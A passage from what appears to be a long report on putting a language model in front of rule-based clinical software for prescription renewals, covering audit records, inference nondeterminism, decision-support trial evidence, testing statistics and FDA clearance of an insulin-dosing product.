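               10:05:30 first copy arrived, ignored
result:        3 months, Hill Street Pharmacy
approval:      procedure: clinical lead and pharmacist
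               this request: none required
```

The record copies the blood pressure reading instead of pointing to the chart. If someone corrects the 128 to 98 next week, the auditor can still see that the software acted on 128.

It also links the dizziness field to the patient's exact words. *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026) describes a contract-checking system that links every finding to the exact words in the document and records the identifier of the rule that produced it. A reviewer can then go straight to the relevant phrase without rereading the whole document.

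The patient's message is only part of what the model receives. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends logging the full prompt, including instructions and any retrieved documents. If a changed instruction caused a misreading, a log of the patient's message alone wouldn't show it.

### What a replay can prove

With such a record, the clinic can run the request again and compare the results. Bray and colleagues prove when the two must match. Let *c* be the accepted structured request and Ω the complete stored state, which includes the data, policy and programs. The result *R* has three parts: the accepted meaning *m*, the value *v* and the supporting evidence *E*. For two successful runs,

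$$c_1=c_2\ \text{and}\ \Omega_1=\Omega_2\ \Rightarrow\ R_1=R_2,\qquad R=(m,v,E)$$

The theorem requires every step to be deterministic, with fixed conventions for sorting, rounding and handling errors. The proof follows the program step by step. The first steps read the same data and so give the same outputs, so the next steps receive the same inputs, and so on to the end. Each run produces a certificate listing the versions of everything it used, so an auditor can confirm that the conditions were met.

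Their system only reads data, while the clinic's also sends orders. A replay at the clinic should use the pharmacy's recorded replies. It must not contact the pharmacy, because it could order more tablets. The stored state must also include the date. The kidney test from August 9 is recent enough in December, but a replay the following September would treat it as too old if the software used the current date.

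Approximate calculations need extra care because small errors can change which items are selected. The triage system ALLMTS, for example, keeps the 50 guidelines that best match a note. Bray and colleagues show that if each similarity score could be off by up to η, the top *k* results are certain to stay the same when the gap between the last score kept and the first score dropped is more than 2η. If those two scores are 0.812 and 0.811 and η is 0.001, the gap is less than 2η, so the two guidelines could change places.

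The guarantee applies only after the system has accepted an interpretation of a message, so it doesn't cover a misreading. To investigate a misreading, the auditor has to go back to the interpretation step, which may not give the same result if run again.

### Why the same message can produce a different reading

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always takes the candidate with the highest score. The scores themselves can still change slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example:

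$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, so it disappears.

Servers process several people's requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size affects how the chips divide up long sums, and therefore the order in which they add the numbers. A different order can change the result slightly, and if two candidate words are almost tied, that can change which one ranks higher. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ too.

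Thinking Machines asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

The effect can also change a conclusion. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. A structured request is much shorter than a worked solution, so it probably changes less often, but a clinic would have to measure that on its own messages.

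#### Removing the variation

Deterministic operation used to be slow, but it is getting faster. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two popular server programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per piece of text as the standard modes. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast calculation routines but stops the batch from influencing which ones the server uses. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more throughput than methods that make every calculation independent of the batch.

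A clinic could also enforce repeatability only for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* does this by checking the output of selected requests and redoing it if necessary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the overhead as roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs repeatability. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduce rounding differences by calculating with more digits.

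A setting labeled "deterministic" may not give identical results in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. Most configurations gave identical scores throughout with one Llama model, but every configuration failed some comparisons of each kind with a Gemma model. The tests compared raw scores bit for bit, so many of the mismatches may not have changed any words. The team's own server, which comes with a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

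All these methods require control over the server. A clinic that rents a model from a provider usually can't choose how the provider batches requests, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a provider may also update the model. The clinic should therefore store the model's original output and start any replay from that output.

#### Repeating the same mistake

Repeatable output can still be wrong, as with the faulty smoking alert. The rules in Guntupalli's contract checker gave identical results in all 300 repeat runs, but on 85 synthetic contracts they raised 14 false alarms and missed five clauses they should have flagged.

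Variation between readings can reveal unclear wording before the system acts. If the system interprets "nearly went over" ten times and gets a near-fall six times and an ordinary dizzy spell four times, the phrase is probably ambiguous and the system should ask the patient. A fully repeatable setup would give the same reading ten times and hide the ambiguity. The clinic can sample several readings, act only if they agree, and record them all.

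### Whether a model can explain its reading

An auditor who finds a wrong "no" in the near-fall field might ask the model why it chose that value. The model will usually give a plausible reason, but the reason may not be what caused the choice.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much the answers of 16 leading models depended on the reasoning steps they wrote out. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason, including o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on mathematics. The low figures mean that a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. They don't necessarily mean that the written reasons are false, since one of the tasks was judging whether a text was positive or negative, which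 a capable model can probably do without any steps. Earlier studies also found low rates of faithful reasoning in Claude and DeepSeek R1, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that they covered only two to four models each.

A more reliable method is to change the input and see whether the output changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this for thousands of odd behaviors. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

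The team also ran its method on reasoning models and found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. It found no evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. After training on the same examples, a different model predicted a model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own, though this test used only two small models. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions either. The researchers searched for unexpected behavior, so their results don't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

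The clinic's auditor can use the same method on a single field. They could replace "nearly went over" with "nearly fell", run both versions 30 times and compare the answers. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the idiom was probably the problem, and the team can add it to the tests. This works only while the clinic can use the same model version, which is another reason to record the version.

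### What an auditor can establish

| Question | Rules alone | Interpretation, then fixed execution | Runtime planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the patient say? | Only the form's answers | The original words | The original words |
| Why did this procedure run? | A written rule | A written rule, given the fields | The model chose the steps |
| Did the required checks run? | The procedure fixes them | The procedure fixes them | The auditor must inspect each run |
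| Can someone reproduce the result? | Yes, from stored data | Yes, from the accepted request | Only by replaying recorded model outputs |
| Who else did a fault affect? | Everyone who met the faulty rule | The same for rules; misreadings need a search | The auditor must search many different runs |

The second column applies when written rules pick the procedure. If the model picks the procedure from a list instead, the auditor can see which name the model returned but can't be sure why.

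An auditor can check a planning agent's run by comparing a complete log of its actions with a list of required checks. Salesforce, which sells an alternative, argues that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review. That argument is too strong if it means that nobody can audit a planning agent. Replaying the log reproduces one run, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with the next similar request. For that, Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring success and failure rates over many runs.

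Using only rules gives the clearest explanation of a decision, but it can leave less evidence about the patient. If a dizzy patient ticks "no" on the form, the record contains a valid answer and nothing that contradicts it. If the patient instead mentions the dizziness in a message, the words stay on file even if the model misses them. The clinic can later search old messages for "dizzy", "swims" or "nearly went over" and call the patients whose dizziness field is "no".

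## How the design compares with validated rule-based clinical decision support

Rule-based clinical decision support is much older than language models, and researchers have tested a good deal of it in controlled trials. A clinic that puts a model in front of such a system would like to keep that evidence. How much it can keep depends on what the earlier tests established, because people use "validated" for at least four different claims:

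- **Guideline match:** the written rules recommend what the guideline recommends.
- **Software match:** the software gives the result that the rules specify.
- **Uptake:** clinicians follow the advice.
- **Patient benefit:** patients do better than they would have done without the system.

For the lisinopril procedure, the clinical lead's review checks whether the rules match the guideline, and the test cases check whether the software follows the rules. Neither shows whether nurses call dizzy patients the same day or whether fewer patients fall, so a system can pass both checks without changing care or outcomes.

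### Sound rules with small effects

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. Each trial compared on-screen advice in the clinicians' usual record system with ordinary care. The advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so about 45% did with the software.

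Thirty of the trials also reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target. The median improvement in these results was 0.3 percentage points. It could be this small even if the recommended care worked. Suppose a treatment brings one in ten of the patients who receive it to their target. If 5.8 more patients in every 100 receive it, only about 0.6 more will reach the target, and a trial would have to be very large to detect that.

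Results also varied widely around the average, with a quarter of the trials reporting gains in recommended care of 10 to 62 points. Gains tended to be larger in children's care and where few patients had been getting the recommended care before, but these two factors left most of the variation unexplained. *Clinical decision support systems for maternity care*, a review of 47 systems, describes an extreme case in which a hospital policy on vaccinating new mothers had no uptake until a fairly simple change to the workflow raised coverage to 59%.

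A careful design process doesn't guarantee uptake. *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested software at 30 primary care centers in Beijing, with 3,390 patients. Kidney specialists and primary care doctors had designed the software together, and another center had piloted it for a year. Doctors at all 30 centers received training on kidney disease, and half the centers also got the software. After six months, the share of patients using one group of kidney-protecting drugs had risen from 46.0% to 61.3% at centers with the software and from 44.2% to 59.7% at the others. The software produced no significant benefit on this or any other main measure.

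Advice about starting these drugs appeared only if a doctor clicked to see it. Doctors clicked on such optional advice 735 times in six months, or about twice a week at each center. In interviews, they said they trusted the system but hesitated to start drugs that have no visible short-term benefit and might cause side effects, especially during a short appointment.

The software may have had more effect where it interrupted clinicians with a warning. Among patients with poor kidney function, 16.3% were taking metformin, a diabetes drug that can be unsafe for them, compared with 24.2% at the other centers. For anti-inflammatory painkillers, the figures were 5.2% and 8.3%. The two groups may have differed in their use of these drugs before the trial, so the warnings are only a likely explanation.

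Results at one hospital are poor predictors of results at another. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reviewed 20 randomized trials of software for kidney patients. Across the four trials that measured dosing in the same way, an appropriate dose was on average 1.76 times as likely with the software as without it. However, results varied so much between trials that the ratio in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 4.14, and a ratio below 1 would mean the software made dosing worse. Clinicians' compliance with the advice ranged from 17% to 74%.

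Some systems do help patients. In one trial of 2,026 American patients in the same review, clinicians took the recommended action in 49.9% of cases with the software, compared with 34.6% without it. Systolic blood pressure fell by 14.6 mmHg with the software and by 11.7 mmHg without it.

Better health is harder to credit to software when care barely changed. *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines in patients* pools nine trials of advice on preventing blood clots in people with an irregular heartbeat. Doctors who had the software prescribed anticoagulants 1.06 times as often, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the pooled results show 82% fewer heart attacks and 89% fewer strokes and other blockages caused by clots. Advice that hardly changed prescribing is unlikely to have caused such large reductions, which more plausibly reflect differences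 between the trials or a small number of events.

### Why clinicians override alerts

Many hospital systems warn prescribers when two medicines may interact. In their meta-analysis *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

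Physicians who override an alert may still intend to follow part of its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a Saudi hospital where physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in a year (92.2%). In about 60% of the overrides, physicians kept the prescription but said they would follow part of the advice. They said they would monitor the patient as recommended in 33% of overrides, the most common reason, and adjust the dose as recommended in another 27.1%.

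Few researchers have checked whether such promises are kept. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined patient outcomes. The share of alert overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an override rate alone doesn't show whether the clinicians or the alerts were at fault.

Clinicians accept more alerts when the alert is relevant to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Based on the paper's counts, they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before and 4% when the patient had not. They probably reasoned that someone who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again.

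A rule that accepts only coded data cannot use a note that reads "took ibuprofen for years, no trouble." A language model could turn the note into a coded field, and the software could then hold back a warning that the doctor would have dismissed anyway. But if the model misread the note, the software would hold back a necessary warning.

Fewer needless alerts would also help clinicians notice the important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing false alarms can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true ones. Some needless alerts occur because they are set to appear in the wrong situations, and a model wouldn't fix those. For example, at the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

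The way an alert works also seems to affect uptake. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, the gain in recommended care was 4.8 points larger when clinicians had to give a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points larger when they could carry out the action from the alert itself. Good input data may matter as well. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, as summarized by Healthcare Economist, put overall uptake of decision support at 34.2%. Uptake was higher where someone had formally checked that the patient data the software needed were available and of good quality. The trials being compared also differed in other ways, so none of these comparisons proves a cause.

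### Computerized insulin dosing

Some software calculates every dose itself instead of commenting on a clinician's choice. Insulin dosing in intensive care is a convenient test of this approach because staff can measure within hours whether a dose worked.

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial of 1,550 patients in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals. For half the patients, nurses adjusted the insulin according to local guidelines. For the others, a program called LOGIC-Insulin recommended each dose and the time of the next measurement, and the nurse could overrule it. Blood glucose was within the target range for a median of 67.0% of the time with the program and 47.1% without it. Dangerously low readings were rare in both groups. New infections, length of hospital stay and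 deaths within 90 days did not differ.

Part of the improvement may come from closer monitoring, since nurses measured glucose every 2.3 hours on average with the program and every 3.0 hours without it. The improvement also depended on which nurses used the program. It was smallest in Leuven, where the researchers had built the program around local practice and the nurses were already keeping average glucose within the target range.

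A later trial compared tight control with a looser policy to test whether reaching such a target benefits patients. The same program guided the tight control, according to the trial's protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges with insulin*. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* reports that tight control changed neither the length of intensive care nor mortality. The program is well validated for controlling glucose, but hospitals can't infer from this that their patients will recover sooner.

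A dosing program also depends on fresh readings. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* covers 4,588 patients whose insulin doses came from another program. Staff recorded 254 episodes of severely low blood glucose. The most common contributing cause was a late measurement, in 170 episodes (66.9%), during which insulin kept flowing at a rate that had suited the previous reading. The program didn't use a language model, so the data a hospital feeds its dosing program can be flawed even before it adds one.

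### Expert systems against language models

An *expert system* is software that applies knowledge entered by hand by specialists. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, stores profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and ranks the ones that best explain a patient's findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, previously unpublished cases, which were therefore unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses.

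In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on rare genetic diseases. They gave 5,213 published cases to seven language models and to Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's abnormalities with stored disease profiles.

| Test | Expert system | Language models |
|---|---|---|
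| Correct diagnosis among 25, with laboratory results | DXplain 72% | GPT-4 64%, Gemini 1.5 58% |
| The same, without laboratory results | DXplain 56% | GPT-4 42%, Gemini 1.5 39% |
| Correct rare disease ranked first | Exomiser 35.5% | o1-preview 23.6% (best of seven) |
| Correct rare disease in the first ten | Exomiser 58.5% | o1-preview 36.8% |

DXplain's lead could be chance, because with 36 cases none of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain's developers also ran the comparison. Exomiser's lead is too large to be chance, but the software that generated the prompts also comes from the initiative that built Exomiser. About 6% of the models' answers didn't match any disease code, which is probably too few to explain a 12-point gap.

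All of these models are old. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 took the test in March 2024, and the o1-preview version dates from September 2024. Newer models have done well in related tests. In Vera Zúñiga's experiment with risk scores, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 working alone matched code that used fields from a small model. DXplain's better result against GPT-4 is therefore not a good reason for a clinic to choose an expert system today.

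The DXplain study is more useful for what it shows about inputs. The models received each case as ordinary text, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Six physicians therefore marked the findings in the cases, and two other researchers translated them into DXplain's terms. As a result, the study compared models working alone with DXplain assisted by eight people.

The three physicians reading each case all agreed on 91% of the findings when they marked every clinical finding, but on only 20% when they marked just those relevant to the diagnosis. Of the findings marked as relevant, half were marked by only one of the three. DXplain also did better with all the findings than with the relevant ones, listing the correct diagnosis in 26 cases instead of 23 when laboratory results were included. A model that fills in fields for such a system should therefore probably report all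 the findings in the note and let the software weigh them. Feldman and colleagues mention preliminary work in which a model did this extraction reliably.

In the test comparing Exomiser with language models, experts had already coded each patient's abnormalities, and a program turned the codes into simple text for the models. Neither Exomiser nor the models had to interpret a doctor's prose, so the result shows only how well each matched findings to diseases.

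#### Following guidelines and prescribing safely

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, though OpenAI has released others since. The researchers gave the model German, European and American guidelines and structured summaries of 30 patients who had had cancer surgery. The model assessed each patient three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

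That answer fully matched the German guidelines for 21 of the 30 patients. The hospital's tumor boards, where specialists agree on a treatment, also fully matched them for 21, and both did so for 17. The model followed the guidelines for all ten patients with stage I disease and for neither of the two with stage IV.

The boards' specialists may have had good reasons, specific to the patient, for their nine departures. The model's variation between runs is harder to defend, because its three answers to identical input agreed completely in only 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline. Software applying written rules would have given the same answer every time, but someone would first have to write rules for these patients, and the late-stage cases would be the hardest to cover.

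Medication safety trials mostly compare software with usual care rather than with another kind of software. Ismail and colleagues looked for both rule-based and machine-learning systems, but the four dosing trials they could pool date from 2009 to 2016. These trials provide no evidence about whether a current language model would catch more dosing errors than a set of rules.

### Point by point

The table compares a rule-based system with the same rules after a clinic adds a model to fill in some of their fields.

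| | Rule-based CDS | The same rules with a model in front |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs accepted | Coded data and forms | The same, plus free text and speech |
| Who supplies structured data | Laboratories, devices, clinicians, patients filling in forms | The model for text; the same sources for the rest |
| Where errors enter | Wrong, missing or late data; faulty rules; ignored advice | The same places, plus misread text |
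| What existing validation still covers | All four claims, while the data, users and setting stay similar | Guideline match and software match |
| What needs validating anew | Changed rules or software; uptake at each new site | The model's fields, the rules' results on those fields, uptake and patient benefit |
| Unusual cases | The rules may misjudge them; a person entering the data may notice | The rules may misjudge them; the model may flag them or force them into a familiar field |
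| Upkeep | Rules, codes and drug lists | The same, plus model versions, prompts and test messages |

Unusual cases are a known weakness of rule-based systems. Hanna and Medford (2025), in *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, credit these systems with enforcing standard practice but find them poor at decisions that depend on context. One of the diagnoses DXplain missed was a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks. The knowledge base counted such a long history too heavily against that diagnosis, so DXplain would have made the same mistake even if a model had recorded the duration correctly.

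A language model can still be useful in such cases as a second opinion. Together, the two language models listed six correct diagnoses that DXplain missed, while DXplain listed seven that GPT-4 missed and nine that Gemini missed. If the two kinds of system disagree about a patient, the software can pass the case to a clinician instead of choosing between them.

### How a 3% input error changes a correct rule's results

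Suppose 1,000 patients ask the clinic to renew their lisinopril. All of them have normal blood pressure and kidney tests, and every message indicates in some way whether the patient feels dizzy. If 100 patients feel dizzy, the procedure should pass their requests to a nurse and renew the other 900 prescriptions.

Suppose two models each fill in the dizziness field correctly for 970 of the messages. Model A makes errors at the same rate in both groups of patients. Model B never enters "yes" when a patient hasn't described dizziness, but it sometimes enters "no" when a patient has.

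| | Correct fields | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fields that are wrong | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Dizzy patients passed to a nurse | 100 | 97 | 70 |
| Dizzy patients sent three months of tablets | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Needless calls by a nurse | 0 | 27 | 0 |

The rule is correct in every column, and the software applies it correctly each time. Both models are 97% accurate. Yet with Model B, 30% of the patients the rule was meant to protect still get tablets, because all of the model's errors occur in the small group where they do harm. A real model may well resemble B more than A, since overlooking a phrase like "nearly went over" is an easier mistake than inventing a symptom. The policy floor would protect only patients who had used the word "dizzy".

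An error in a number is different because its effect depends on how close the reading is to the cutoff of 100. If a reading of 128 goes into the record 3% too high, as 132, the patient gets the same renewal. If a reading of 98 goes in as 101, a patient whom a nurse should have called gets three months of tablets. The overall harm depends on how many patients have readings close to 100.

In general, for a single field,

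$$\Pr(\text{wrong result})=\Pr(\text{wrong field})\times\Pr(\text{result changes}\mid\text{wrong field})$$

In the table, the last factor is 1 because only dizziness separates the two outcomes. For a patient with a pressure of 95, that factor is 0 because the nurse will call anyway. If a procedure takes five fields from the model and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 14% of requests will have at least one wrong field, although some of those errors won't change the result.

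### Whether validated rules stay valid

According to a common argument, validated rules stay valid only if the model supplies inputs as accurate as those used in the validation. Results from the triage system ALLMTS support this. With the same guidelines and software, it was far less accurate on case descriptions from other sources than on notes written to suit the guidelines.

However, this argument applies to uptake and patient benefit, which researchers can measure only with the data, staff and patients they have at the time. It doesn't apply to the guideline match or the software match, because a rule that sends dizzy patients to a nurse is still the right rule even if the dizziness field is wrong.

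Equal accuracy isn't enough either. If the clinic had validated its procedure on fields containing Model A's kinds of errors, switching to Model B would leave accuracy at 97% but endanger ten times as many patients.

The model's fields don't have to be nearly perfect either, because the old ones weren't. Suppose 15 of the 100 dizzy patients would have wrongly ticked "no" on the clinic's website form. Model A's three misses are a clear improvement on that, but they are more than the one missed by a nurse who asks every patient.

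The clinic should therefore compare the actions the procedure selects, not the fields themselves. Nurses can fill in the fields for a set of old messages, and the software can run the procedure once on the nurses' fields and once on the model's. Staff count the patients who would have received a different action, with missed dangers counted separately from needless calls. The set needs plenty of messages from dizzy patients, or it will contain too few cases that could reveal the errors that matter most. This comparison can show whether the model has made a working procedure worse, though it can't show that patients do better.

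Even with a good result, the trials of on-screen advice are not fully relevant to a system that acts by itself, because in most of them the software advised a clinician, who made the decision. If an input error stops a reminder from appearing, the patient receives usual care. If advice raises the share of patients who get recommended care by 5.8 points and input errors suppress it for 3% of the patients who need it, the gain falls to about 5.6 points. Even if errors suppressed it for 30%, about 4.1 points would remain.

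Automatic execution removes the problem of uptake, because no busy doctor has to click on anything. It also removes the clinician who might have overridden a bad result. When Model B overlooks a patient's dizziness, the software sends three months of tablets, whereas in usual care a nurse would have read the message.

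## Testing, regulatory clearance and staged release

Before a clinic lets software renew prescriptions without a nurse reading each message, it needs to know how often the software would make a mistake. Engineers can check the procedures completely because a decision table has a limited number of cases. They can only sample the ways patients might word a message, so testing interpretation gives an estimate of the error rate, which applies only to the version of the model tested.

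### A test plan for lisinopril renewals

| Part | Test material | Passing result | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | All 81 combinations, plus values on each side of every limit | The approved action every time | A change to a rule, code or data source |
| Interpretation | Real messages, with fields filled in by nurses | Missed dangers and needless calls below limits set beforehand | A change to the model, prompt or fields |
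| Whole system | Real messages, copies of charts and a simulated pharmacy | The action that the nurses' fields would give, carried out once | A change to any part |

A program can run all 81 combinations in well under a second and compare each action with the one the clinical lead approved. This doesn't fully test the limits, because all pressures of 100 or over count as one group. If a programmer typed 110 instead of 100, a test that used 95 and 128 to represent the groups would still pass. So the team also runs its earlier boundary cases, 99 and 100, and adds kidney tests dated a day either side of 12 months ago.

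Engineers should test interpretation on real messages, with their typing errors and half-finished sentences. The ALLMTS results showed that tidy examples from the project team could be badly misleading. Engineers should also keep the test messages separate from the ones they use to improve the prompt.

The clinic needs a random sample of messages as well as a set that report symptoms. The random sample shows how the system would perform on an ordinary day, including how many unnecessary calls the nurses would make. Mixing the two sets would make symptoms look more common than they are and distort these estimates.

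Parts of the system can pass their own tests and still fail when combined. Suppose a patient writes "two boxes left", and the model and the nurse who prepares the test both enter 2, so the interpretation test counts the model's answer as correct. But the procedure treats the 2 as two tablets, so the patient, who is overdue for a kidney test, gets an emergency supply on top of two full boxes. The whole-system test can expose such mistakes if someone compares the action with the original message. The simulated pharmacy in that test should also lose some confirmations and accept some orders late.

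The clinic can then do a *shadow run*, in which the system processes live messages but none of its decisions take effect. Nurses work as usual, and staff later compare the nurses' actions with the system's decisions. This tests the system on this month's messages instead of last year's. A shadow run can't test follow-up questions or the read-back, because patients never see them.

Whenever the model changes, the team repeats the interpretation and whole-system tests, even if the provider calls the change a minor update. The procedure tests remain valid, though rerunning them takes almost no effort. To save nurses' time, engineers can run the old and new models on the same 2,000 messages and pick out those that lead to different actions. If there are 30, the nurses can read all of them. This comparison misses errors that both models make, so the clinic still needs the messages that nurses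 have labeled.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the model fills in the fields correctly for 100 messages out of 100. Its true error rate probably isn't zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

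Under the statistical *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
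| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The limit rises quickly once errors appear. With one error in 250 cases it is about 1.9%, and with two it is about 2.5%.

Only cases in which the error could have happened count towards *n*. If 25 of 250 messages mention dizziness and the model catches all 25, the upper limit on its miss rate for dizzy patients is 3/25, or 12%, not 3/250, or 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 messages about dizziness, all caught. If one renewal request in ten mentions dizziness, a random sample would need about 3,000 messages to include that many, so using a separate set of symptom messages saves a lot of work.

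The cases also have to be independent. A hundred rewordings of one message mostly test the same difficulty, and so do ten messages from the same patient. The rule also doesn't correct for a poor choice of messages. If they all come from patients who write fluent English, the result applies only to patients like them.

### UpDoc and insulin doses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and the clearance was announced in June 2026. The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case another insulin-dosing system, d-Nav.

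The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc divides work among the clinician, the patient and the software. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the blood glucose target. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, text or manual entry, and a glucose meter can also send readings directly. The software then computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's plan.

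In an invented example, a dosing plan adds two units when the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient's readings are 115, 124 and 120, which average about 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the system transcribes "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 131 and the software adds two units, correctly applying the plan to a wrong number.

The summary contains no error rate for spoken or typed readings. Its evidence consists of usability studies with patients and clinicians, and software documents covering testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity. The entries under "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" are both "Not applicable". The FDA therefore cleared UpDoc without relying on a trial of whether it improves patients' health.

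The document is good evidence that fixed software computes the doses, but it doesn't establish whether a generative model interprets speech. It never mentions a language model or artificial intelligence. It names a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service", but doesn't explain how the Conversation Service interprets speech.

The conditions for future updates also reflect the separation. The FDA agreed in advance to certain changes, such as new brands of insulin and new ways to enter data. Each update must pass all of its automated tests and keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Exact matching is a reasonable requirement for numbers imported from another app, but no system that interprets free speech could guarantee it for every patient, so voice input also needs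 a measured error rate.

The agreed changes also include Spanish and Mandarin for instructions and screens, which count as interface improvements under the plan. If patients could also report readings in those languages, UpDoc would need a new set of real recordings for each language.

#### An earlier trial of a voice assistant

The product's history includes a small eight-week trial that Nayak, Vakili and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. They gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant on a smart speaker, which asked for their readings and told them how to adjust their insulin under a clinician's protocol. Another 16 received ordinary care.

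| | Voice assistant | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the blood glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average adherence to insulin | 82.9% | 50.2% |

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the benefit may have come from daily contact with the assistant, since patients who hear from someone every day are more likely to take their insulin. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the service as a whole than for any one part of it.

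The trial also provides little information about rare harms. Even if none of the 16 patients had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could, by the rule of three, still be nearly one in five. Because the trial took place in 2021 and 2022, its results may not apply to a newer system that interprets speech differently.

### When advice software counts as a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one from January 6. It is guidance, so it doesn't bind companies or the FDA.

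| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
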